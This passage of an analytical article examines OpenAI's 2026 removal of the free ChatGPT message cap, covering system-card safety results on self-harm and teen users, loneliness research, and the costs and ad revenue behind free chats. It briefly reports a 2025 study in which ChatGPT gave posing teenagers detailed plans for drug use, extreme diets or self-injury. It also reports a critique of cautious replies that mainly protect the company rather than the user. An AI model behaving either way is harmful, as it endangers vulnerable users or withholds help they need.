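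The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection in a 2026 review of the earlier GPT-5.6 system card, which is that obeying OpenAI's policy is different from helping the user. He called the simulations an excellent idea because, in his view, the cases where chatbots had contributed to terrible outcomes all involved long exchanges. But he argued that the best rate of policy violations is above zero. A person in danger may need a frank conversation, and a model can get a perfect score with cautious replies that mainly protect the company.

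Some of Luna's failures may therefore be replies that a counsellor would find reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without transcripts. The same objection applies to GPT-5.5 Instant, so it explains the drop only if the August models' rule-breaking replies are more helpful than the June model's were, and there is no particular reason to think they are.

### OpenAI's reply, and how to test it

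OpenAI responded to the self-harm result by saying that it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" during online experimentation, in which a company usually gives a new model to some users and compares the results with everyone else's. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

OpenAI's reply could well be right. An artificial user trying to provoke a bad answer is not a typical person in distress, and the app's other safeguards were presumably active in the experiment. But OpenAI gives no number of users or messages, no rate for either model and no margin of error. The reply appears in a passage about Sol, so it is unclear whether the experiment included Luna. Because OpenAI published it before the cap ended, any free users in the experiment had probably been chatting under the old limits.

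The size of the experiment matters because harmful replies are rare. In July, OpenAI estimated that the original GPT-5.6 Sol would give disallowed replies on mental health about 0.02% of the time in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. In the August simulations, Sol's failure rate on mental health was 1.9%, nearly a hundred times higher. The two figures are for different releases of Sol, but they give an idea of how much harder the tests are than everyday use.

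Suppose the true rate with the old model was 20 in 100,000. These are the approximate numbers of messages an experiment would need from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase:

| Rate with the new model | Increase | Messages needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100,000 | Triple | 40,000 |
| 40 in 100,000 | Double | 120,000 |
| 25 in 100,000 | One quarter | 1.4 million |

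The actual number of messages needed would be higher, because one person's messages resemble each other. OpenAI could still collect enough easily, because a billion people use ChatGPT every week. Publishing the number of messages would show whether the experiment was small enough to have missed a doubling or large enough to make OpenAI's reply quite convincing.

Rare failures also add up at this scale. If a billion people each received ten replies a week, a 0.02% failure rate would mean two million disallowed replies a week.

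For its July estimate, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol rewrite only the last reply. This shows how Sol responds to a conversation that another model has shaped, but not where Sol would have led the conversation over 40 replies of its own, so the method would not be enough by itself. OpenAI used it only for Sol and left out conversations with images or other media.

A better test would follow real conversations from the first message to the last, with users' permission. OpenAI would report the rate of harmful replies for each model and plan, separately for short and long chats, and clinicians would check a sample of the automatic grader's decisions. If Luna's rate in long free chats matched GPT-5.5 Instant's, the simulated result would matter much less.

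OpenAI's later results do not show whether it found the cause. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulation. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, with no significant differences found by OpenAI. The health scores in the same document are those of the July release, so the baseline for the simulations was probably that release too. Even if free users eventually get GPT-6 Luna, these results give little reason to expect a large improvement in long conversations about self-harm.

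### What protections do users under 18 get?

The August system card was the first in which OpenAI reported separate tests for users under 18. They use difficult examples based on real conversations, and OpenAI judges them by stricter rules than it applies to adults:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
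| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The largest gain is on eating disorders, where Luna's failures fell from 36.5 to 19 per 100 replies. On age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, they fell from 27.5 to 14.3. Both rates are still high, even for hard examples. Emotional reliance, the subject most closely tied to long chats, is the only one on which both new models scored lower than the June version, though only slightly.

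OpenAI reports gains in this part of the card but also says it observed no statistically significant differences. These statements are hard to reconcile for eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 to 0.810. On a simple comparison, that rise would fail to reach significance only if the test had fewer than about 50 examples. Either the test is that small, or OpenAI meant its remark about significance to cover only some of the subjects. The gains are encouraging but need to be confirmed in a larger test.

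OpenAI says it trained the models not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers, not to encourage them to try age-restricted challenges, and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need support, the models should encourage them to talk to a parent, a teacher or another trusted person.

On 18 August, shortly after the text cap was due to end, OpenAI launched a separate version of the app for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes several features that affect how long or how intensively a teenager uses it:

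- Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away after using ChatGPT for a long time.
- Quiet Hours let parents block access at set times, such as overnight.
- Homework reminders appear when a teenager seems to want a finished assignment, and point them to Study Mode, which works through the problem in steps.
- Parents can receive a notification in a few high-risk situations, which now include some related to eating disorders.

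The chatbot should also avoid romantic language and never suggest that it has feelings or is conscious.

Of these features, only Quiet Hours stops a teenager from chatting, and it works only if the teenager's and parent's accounts are linked. Both people have to agree to link them, according to *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). The break reminders are on by default, but OpenAI describes them as encouragement and doesn't say how long someone has to chat before one appears. The announcement includes no evidence that teenagers take the breaks.

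The teen rules apply only if ChatGPT identifies a user as under 18. Users get the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if ChatGPT's software estimates that they are under 18 from signs such as the kinds of questions they ask. OpenAI doesn't verify ages, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 and writes like an adult could get the adult version. The launch announcement gives no error rate for the age estimates. The test scores for under-18s don't include these errors, because the tests measure how the models behave once the teen rules apply.

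A watchdog group's research from 2025, which Ortutay recalls, gave good reason to add protections. Researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. The research predates both the August models and the teen version, so it doesn't show how either would respond now.

### The other safety results

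The August models mostly matched the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on the rest of the disallowed-content tests for adults. Luna did better than the June model on gore. Sol did worse on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI says a separate safeguard in ChatGPT is meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. Both models resisted attempts to trick them into breaking the rules about as well as recent predecessors did. OpenAI treats Sol and Luna, the default for free users, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, as it did the July models. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat; in cybersecurity, it means a model could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks. Neither model reaches the top level, "Critical", and both have the safeguards against misuse that OpenAI developed for the July models.

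### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

OpenAI's simulations test what the model writes, so they can't show how months of long conversations affect a person, even if every reply follows the rules. Studies of users address that question more directly, but the best-known ones come from 2025, before text chats became unlimited for free users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. The study covered more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day.

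In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end of the study, and to socialise less with other people. The voice versions seemed to have some advantage over text at first, but this faded among heavy users. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, though they also tended to be less dependent.

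The researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic, and participants decided how long to chat beyond the minimum, so the trial doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may chat more because they are lonely, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both loneliness and heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

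In other experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the reduction appeared consistently over a week. These results don't contradict the MIT trial, because a short conversation may relieve loneliness that evening while long daily sessions could still take time away from friends. Testing this would take a study of heavy users over many months.

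The risk is probably concentrated in a small group of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) combined the same trial with an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence, though this is again a correlation.

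OpenAI itself estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. If that share were unchanged in August 2026, it would amount to 1.5 million of the billion people OpenAI said were using ChatGPT each week. The estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

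Teenagers use chatbots for company much more widely than that. Ortutay cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that promotes sensible use of digital media. It found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship and half did so regularly. Seeking companionship is far from the same as dependence, but Sam Altman has described emotional overreliance as "a really common thing" among young people and said that OpenAI is trying to study it.

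### Has anyone measured what removing the cap did?

OpenAI published its August announcement and system card before the cap ended, so it could not have measured the effect of removing the cap in either. Its September system card compares models with each other rather than limited with unlimited access. The 2025 studies predate the change. None of this evidence shows whether free users now have longer conversations, or whether this makes them feel better or worse.

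The effect may be smaller than the word "unlimited" suggests, because free users who reached the old cap could keep chatting with a "mini" model. For example, if someone sent 60 messages in an evening under the limit of 10 that free users reportedly had in March, the main model would have answered the first 10 and the mini model most or all of the rest, whereas Luna now answers all 60.

Better replies might still keep people talking, and the switch to a weaker model may have led some of them to stop. A simple comparison of July and September can't show which effect is larger. Luna arrived only days before the cap was due to end, the Think button began appearing at about the same time, and the teen version followed within about a week. The new school year would also have changed how many young people use ChatGPT.

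A controlled experiment could separate these changes. OpenAI would give everyone Luna but keep the old cap for a small, randomly chosen group for a few months. It could then compare how much the two groups chatted, and ask volunteers in both about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference between them would be good evidence that the cap had an effect. OpenAI would need to report results for the heaviest users separately, since a large change among 1% of people would barely move the average.

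The August card's comparisons omit GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, the model that often wrote the later messages in long free conversations before August. If Mini handled conversations about self-harm worse than Luna does, ending the cap may have made the longest free chats safer, even though Luna scores lower than the main model it replaced.

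## How does OpenAI pay for unlimited free text, and what does it gain?

A short exchange with GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a tenth of a cent at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Ads on the Free and Go plans may already bring in enough to cover ordinary text chats, though OpenAI has not published the figures needed to confirm this. The company as a whole still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns, so investors are paying for part of everything it does, including free chats.

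### What does a message cost?

Developers pay for each token a model reads (input) or writes (output). On 30 July 2026, a week before it announced unlimited chats, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the new price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The prices had been $1.00 and $6.00 since Luna's release three weeks earlier.

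Take a 75-word question and a 300-word reply, or about 100 tokens in and 400 out. Luna also has to read OpenAI's instructions and the user's memories, which might add 2,000 tokens (a guess). The exchange then costs:

- 2,100 input tokens at $0.20 per million: $0.00042
- 400 output tokens at $1.20 per million: $0.00048
- Total: $0.0009, or 0.09 cents

A dollar buys about 1,100 exchanges like this. If the user taps Think and Luna writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning first, the cost of an exchange triples to 0.27 cents, because reasoning counts as output.

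Later messages in a long conversation cost more because the model has to reread the whole chat before each reply. By the 28th exchange of this kind, Luna reads 15,600 tokens to write 400. OpenAI reduces the expense by caching, or saving the model's work on the earlier part of the chat. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, lists cached input at $0.02 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. Saving input to the cache costs $0.25 per million.

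| Conversation | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 exchange | 2,100 | 400 | 0.09 cents | No saving |
| 28 exchanges, filling a 16,000-token window | 247,800 | 11,200 | 6.3 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 50 exchanges, filling a 27,000-token window | 717,500 | 20,000 | 16.8 cents | 4.4 cents |

The last column is for a user who never pauses long enough for the saved work to expire. If a user returns to a chat the next day, the first new message would probably cost OpenAI the full price.

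Limiting the length of each chat therefore saves OpenAI a lot of money. Without caching, 500 short exchanges would cost about $12.90 in a single chat, but about $1.13 if the user had to start a new chat after every 28 exchanges.

Changing the model probably saved even more. Terra's July price was half that of GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, 25 times Luna's price after the cut. If GPT-5.5 Instant was as expensive to run as the version developers bought, OpenAI could answer 25 times as many free messages with Luna for the same money. But Instant may well have been cheaper, and the "mini" model that took over once users hit the old cap was presumably cheaper still, so the real saving is probably smaller.

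### Why the list price is not OpenAI's cost

The list price normally includes a profit, and OpenAI doesn't say how much. A company can also sell below cost for a while to attract customers.

OpenAI attributed July's 80% price cut to greater efficiency, but the savings it quantified are much smaller. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that better low-level code for its chips cut the cost of running models by 20%. It also reports that an improvement in speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once, produced over 15% more tokens for the same work. If both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, they would lower its cost by about 30%. OpenAI also said that spreading requests more evenly across its chips had "dramatically reduced" costs, but gave no number. The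 rest of the price cut could have come from that, from savings OpenAI didn't mention, or from accepting a smaller profit.

The cost of a free message also depends on when the user sends it. OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity. At a busy hour, a chip that answers a free question can't serve a paying customer, while at a quiet hour it might otherwise be idle. For the same reason, OpenAI gives developers using some newer models 30% off requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. ChatGPT conversations can't easily be delayed this way because users expect a reply within seconds.

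The estimates here leave out expenses beyond running the model, such as the app, the separate safety checks and staff.

Free text could soon become even cheaper for OpenAI to provide. OpenAI charges developers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. At those prices, the short exchange would cost 0.04 cents. The lower cost would give OpenAI a financial reason to complete the move of free users to GPT-6 Luna that it announced in October.

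### Why text, and not images, voice or agents?

OpenAI's November price list shows how much more the other features cost. The image row assumes 1,000 output tokens per image, and the actual number varies:

| Use | List price | Short text exchanges for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| One web search | 1 cent, plus tokens | 11 |
| One image | 3 cents | 33 |
| One data analysis session of up to 20 minutes | 3 cents | 33 |
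| One minute of voice with GPT-Live-1 | 5 cents | 56 |
| One hour of voice with GPT-Live-1 | $3 | 3,333 |

Free users get a smaller voice model, for which the list gives no price, so their voice chats probably cost less than this.

People also can't use text very fast. Sending a short message every minute for 16 hours would cost about 86 cents at list price if the model didn't have to reprocess a long chat history. Using GPT-Live-1 for 16 hours would cost $48.

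Agents are expensive because one user request can lead to many model requests. OpenAI's engineers give the example of a task with 30 model requests, and the agent may resend its instructions and earlier results with each one. Free users' coding tasks in Codex also run on Terra, which costs ten times as much as Luna. Even if each request were no bigger than a short chat exchange, the task would cost 27 cents, as much as 300 such exchanges with Luna.

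Cost doesn't explain all of OpenAI's choices. OpenAI limits uploads, although Luna can read a 10,000-word document once for about 0.27 cents, the price of three short exchanges. Storing and rereading documents adds to the cost, but the limit probably also exists to sell subscriptions. Web search is probably unlimited for free users, even though an answer that uses it costs at least 12 times as much as a plain one at list prices. OpenAI may pay far less for a search than it charges, or it may accept the expense because answers without up-to-date sources would be much less useful.

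### How the ads work

OpenAI launched its ad platform in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Ads appear in a "sponsored" section below ChatGPT's reply. In Engadget's example, someone who asks how to make a Caesar salad sees an ad for a dressing.

The system picks an ad to match the current conversation. Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the answers, that advertisers can't see private conversations, and that users can control how their ads are personalised.

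OpenAI also says it won't show ads when people discuss sensitive topics, such as their own health or mental wellbeing, so the rest of the service has to subsidise those conversations. The ad rule weakens the suspicion that OpenAI lifted the cap to make money from long emotional chats, but it works only if the software detects when a conversation has become sensitive.

### What do the ads earn?

OpenAI usually reports its ad income as an annualised run rate, which takes the revenue from a recent period and scales it up to 12 months. The reported rate rose quickly in 2026:

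| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|
| March | $100 million |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* gives the March figure, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) attributes the last two to Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. The last figure warrants the most caution, because advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday and the rate could fall in January.

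Ad income for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. Even if ads earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from February to August and $3 billion from September to December, the total would be about $1.6 billion. In April, OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*.

More messages should give OpenAI more chances to show ads, but its ad business was also expanding for other reasons, so the growth since August does not show that unlimited chats brought in more ad money. At the end of August, OpenAI said ads were available in over 40 countries. The Information reported 83 in October, and said the number of advertisers had risen from 20,000 to more than 100,000 since late August. The holiday season followed. OpenAI would have to publish ad income per user from before and after the cap ended for anyone to separate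 these effects.

Advertisers also disagree about whether the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* reported that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion milestone, advertising agencies had written on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI didn't respond to any agency directly, but its announcement cited an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads over 28 days. OpenAI chose that example, so it is weak evidence of how the ads perform for the tens of thousands of other advertisers. Many of the new advertisers may only be experimenting, and will stay only if the ads bring them customers.

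### Do the ads cover the cost of free chats?

Spread across a billion weekly users, $1 billion in ad revenue is $1 per person per year. This table shows how many messages per person that would pay for at Luna's list price:

| Annualised ad revenue | Per user per year | Short exchanges covered per week | Messages covered per week in full 28-exchange chats, without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 | 21 | 9 |
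| $2 billion | $2 | 43 | 17 |
| $3 billion | $3 | 64 | 26 |

OpenAI has not said how many messages the average free user has sent since August. Participants in a 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI sent about 11 a day, but the researchers had asked them to use ChatGPT every day. If ordinary users send half as many, ad revenue at the $3 billion rate would cover the cost of plain text for most patterns of use, though at the August rate it probably wouldn't have.

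The calculation could err in either direction. OpenAI also has to pay its sales staff and partners from ad revenue, and free users add costs when they search the web, make images and use voice chat. But the billion users include Plus and Pro subscribers, whose fees pay for their own chats, and OpenAI's actual cost per message could be well below the list price.

Only part of this expense is new, because OpenAI was already paying for the messages free users sent under the old cap. Removing the cap added the cost of any extra messages, plus the difference in cost between Luna and the mini model for messages past the old limit.

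### Training on free users' chats

By default, OpenAI can use conversations from free accounts to train future models. According to Engadget's guide, users can stop this on the ChatGPT website by clicking the profile icon, choosing Settings and then Data Controls, and turning off "Improve the model for everyone".

In October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN, but said that locking a chat doesn't change the user's model-improvement setting. OpenAI may therefore still use a locked chat for training if the user hasn't opted out.

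Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much money these conversations are worth. They show what people ask in their own words and where the model goes wrong. OpenAI built one of its accuracy tests from chats in which users had reported an error. But a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI had an enormous supply of conversations before August. Another million requests to reword an email would teach it very little, so training data alone is a weak reason to remove the cap. Long conversations might be more useful, since a weaker model often wrote the later replies under the old cap.

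### Does unlimited text sell more subscriptions?

The remaining limits give free users several reasons to upgrade. OpenAI also offers Plus beside the Think button, so people see the offer when they want a better answer, which is probably a good time to sell them a better model.

One US Plus subscription would pay for about 150 free users who each send 30 short messages a week. Each of those users costs about $1.40 a year at Luna's list price. The subscription brings in $240 a year, and the same 30 messages a week on GPT-5.6 Sol at Instant would cost about $26 at OpenAI's August list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. That leaves $214 for free users, or less if the subscriber often used higher effort.

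Removing the cap also means that people who only wanted more messages no longer have to pay for a subscription. OpenAI has not published how many people upgraded or cancelled after August, so the overall effect on subscriptions is unknown.

OpenAI's total revenue is only weak evidence of how many new Plus subscribers it has gained. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. Insiders said that customers hadn't increased their spending. This makes a large increase in Plus subscribers unlikely, but changes in business sales could easily hide a modest one.

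### Can OpenAI afford it?

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. That was down from about $2.50 in the second quarter, but the loss grew by $0.8 billion. Landymore gives a higher third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, presumably because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs.

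Free text accounts for a small part of the adjusted loss. If a billion people each sent 30 short messages a week, the messages would cost about $350 million a quarter at list price, or 3% of the loss. If every message belonged to a 28-exchange chat and OpenAI saved nothing by caching, they would cost about $880 million, or 8%. Restoring the cap would do little to make the company profitable.

Ads are also still a small part of OpenAI's income, since even the Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion is only 6% of the $50 billion total. OpenAI clearly expects more from them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses when asked about the slowdown.

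OpenAI depends on investors to keep funding it while it loses this much. Landymore also cites a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If money became tight, OpenAI could first shorten free chats, show more ads or tighten the limits on images and voice. It could also break its most visible promise and bring back the text cap, since it tells free users that limits can change.

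### Why did OpenAI remove the cap?

OpenAI says it made the change so that more people can benefit from AI. Its August announcement says that "access shapes opportunity" and does not mention ads. The change is useful to people who can't pay, especially those who used to run out of messages mid-task. But this aim can't explain the timing, because OpenAI had described its mission in similar terms for years while capping free messages.

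The fall in Luna's price a week earlier explains the timing better, because a message cap makes less sense when each message costs so little. In July, OpenAI quoted one of its customers, Replit's president Michele Catasta, who called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter".

Competition probably contributed, though the evidence is more about developers than free users. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. It also noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks. That pressure may have led to a cheaper Luna, which made unlimited chats affordable. This evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was losing free users to another chatbot.

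Advertising gives OpenAI a lasting reason to keep free text unlimited. Under a subscription model, a free user who chats all day only costs OpenAI money, but with ads the same person can bring in revenue. OpenAI made this connection in its August post on ads, which describes "an advertising-supported free tier" that helps keep ChatGPT available. However, OpenAI promised unlimited text to Free and Go users in general while ads were available in only some countries, which counts against ads as the immediate cause. OpenAI may have expected ads to reach the other countries later, as they did in many cases.

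These explanations are compatible. Most likely, the lower cost made the change possible in August, and the prospect of ad income made it attractive. OpenAI may also sincerely want wider access, but it would have had financial reasons to make the change even if it didn't.

### How do rivals' free plans compare?

OpenAI's offer is hard to compare with Claude's free plan because Anthropic doesn't publish exact limits either, according to Engadget. Before the August change, NDTV contrasted ChatGPT's free GPT-5.5 Instant with Claude Opus 4.7, which only paying customers could use. That comparison favors OpenAI because it matches OpenAI's everyday model with one of Anthropic's strongest. OpenAI also kept the full GPT-5.5 for subscribers.

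Developer prices at least show how expensive it would be for a rival to match the offer with one of its cheap models. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison compared Luna with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 after the July price cut:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The short exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.09 cents |
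| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | 0.11 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | 0.41 cents |

(Willison's post gives Flash-Lite's input price as $0.025, evidently a slip, since it calls Luna the cheaper of the two.)

Judging by list prices, matching OpenAI's offer would cost Google only slightly more than it costs OpenAI if Google used Flash-Lite. It would cost Anthropic about four and a half times as much if it used Haiku. These prices don't show how many free messages either company allows, which model answers them, or what the models cost to run, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's free text plan was the most generous in August or is now.

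### Is Go still worth paying for?

Someone who only types questions now gains almost nothing over Free by paying $8 a month for Go. Go has the same model, unlimited text and Think button as Free, and it may show ads. Before August, Go's higher message limit was one of its clearest advantages.

The argument that Go has little left to sell is weaker for people who use other features:

| Feature | Free | Go |
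|---|---|---|
| Voice with the mini model | Daily limit, no figure | Up to 3 hours a day |
| File uploads and images | Limited | Higher limits, no current figures |
| Audio uploads | No | Yes |
| Files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint | No | Yes, on the web |

Go may have only part of the feature in the last row. OpenAI's release note includes Go in one list of plans with these connections but leaves it out of another.

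In January, OpenAI promised that Go would offer ten times as many images as the free plan, which was reported in March to allow three a day. If both figures still hold, Go allows 30 a day. At an assumed three cents per image, a subscriber would have to make about 270 a month to get $8 worth at developer prices. Few people need that many, but someone preparing pictures for a class or a small shop could easily need more than three in a day, and on the free plan they would have to wait.

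Three hours of voice a day could alone be worth the money for someone who talks to ChatGPT while driving or practises a language aloud. Free users can judge whether to pay by how often the app tells them they have reached a limit. If they rarely see that message, Go would change very little for them. If they mainly want stronger answers or no ads, they need Plus, since Go provides neither.

OpenAI has good reason to keep Go attractive. In a year, a US subscriber pays $96, while ads bring in an average of $1 to $3 per user at the rates reported since August. Losing one such subscriber to the free plan therefore costs OpenAI as much as it earns from showing ads to 32 to 96 average users. OpenAI has added features to Go since August and introduced a new way to pay for it in Vietnam in October, so it is evidently still trying to sell the plan. It hasn't said how many people subscribe to Go, or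 how many left once free text became unlimited.
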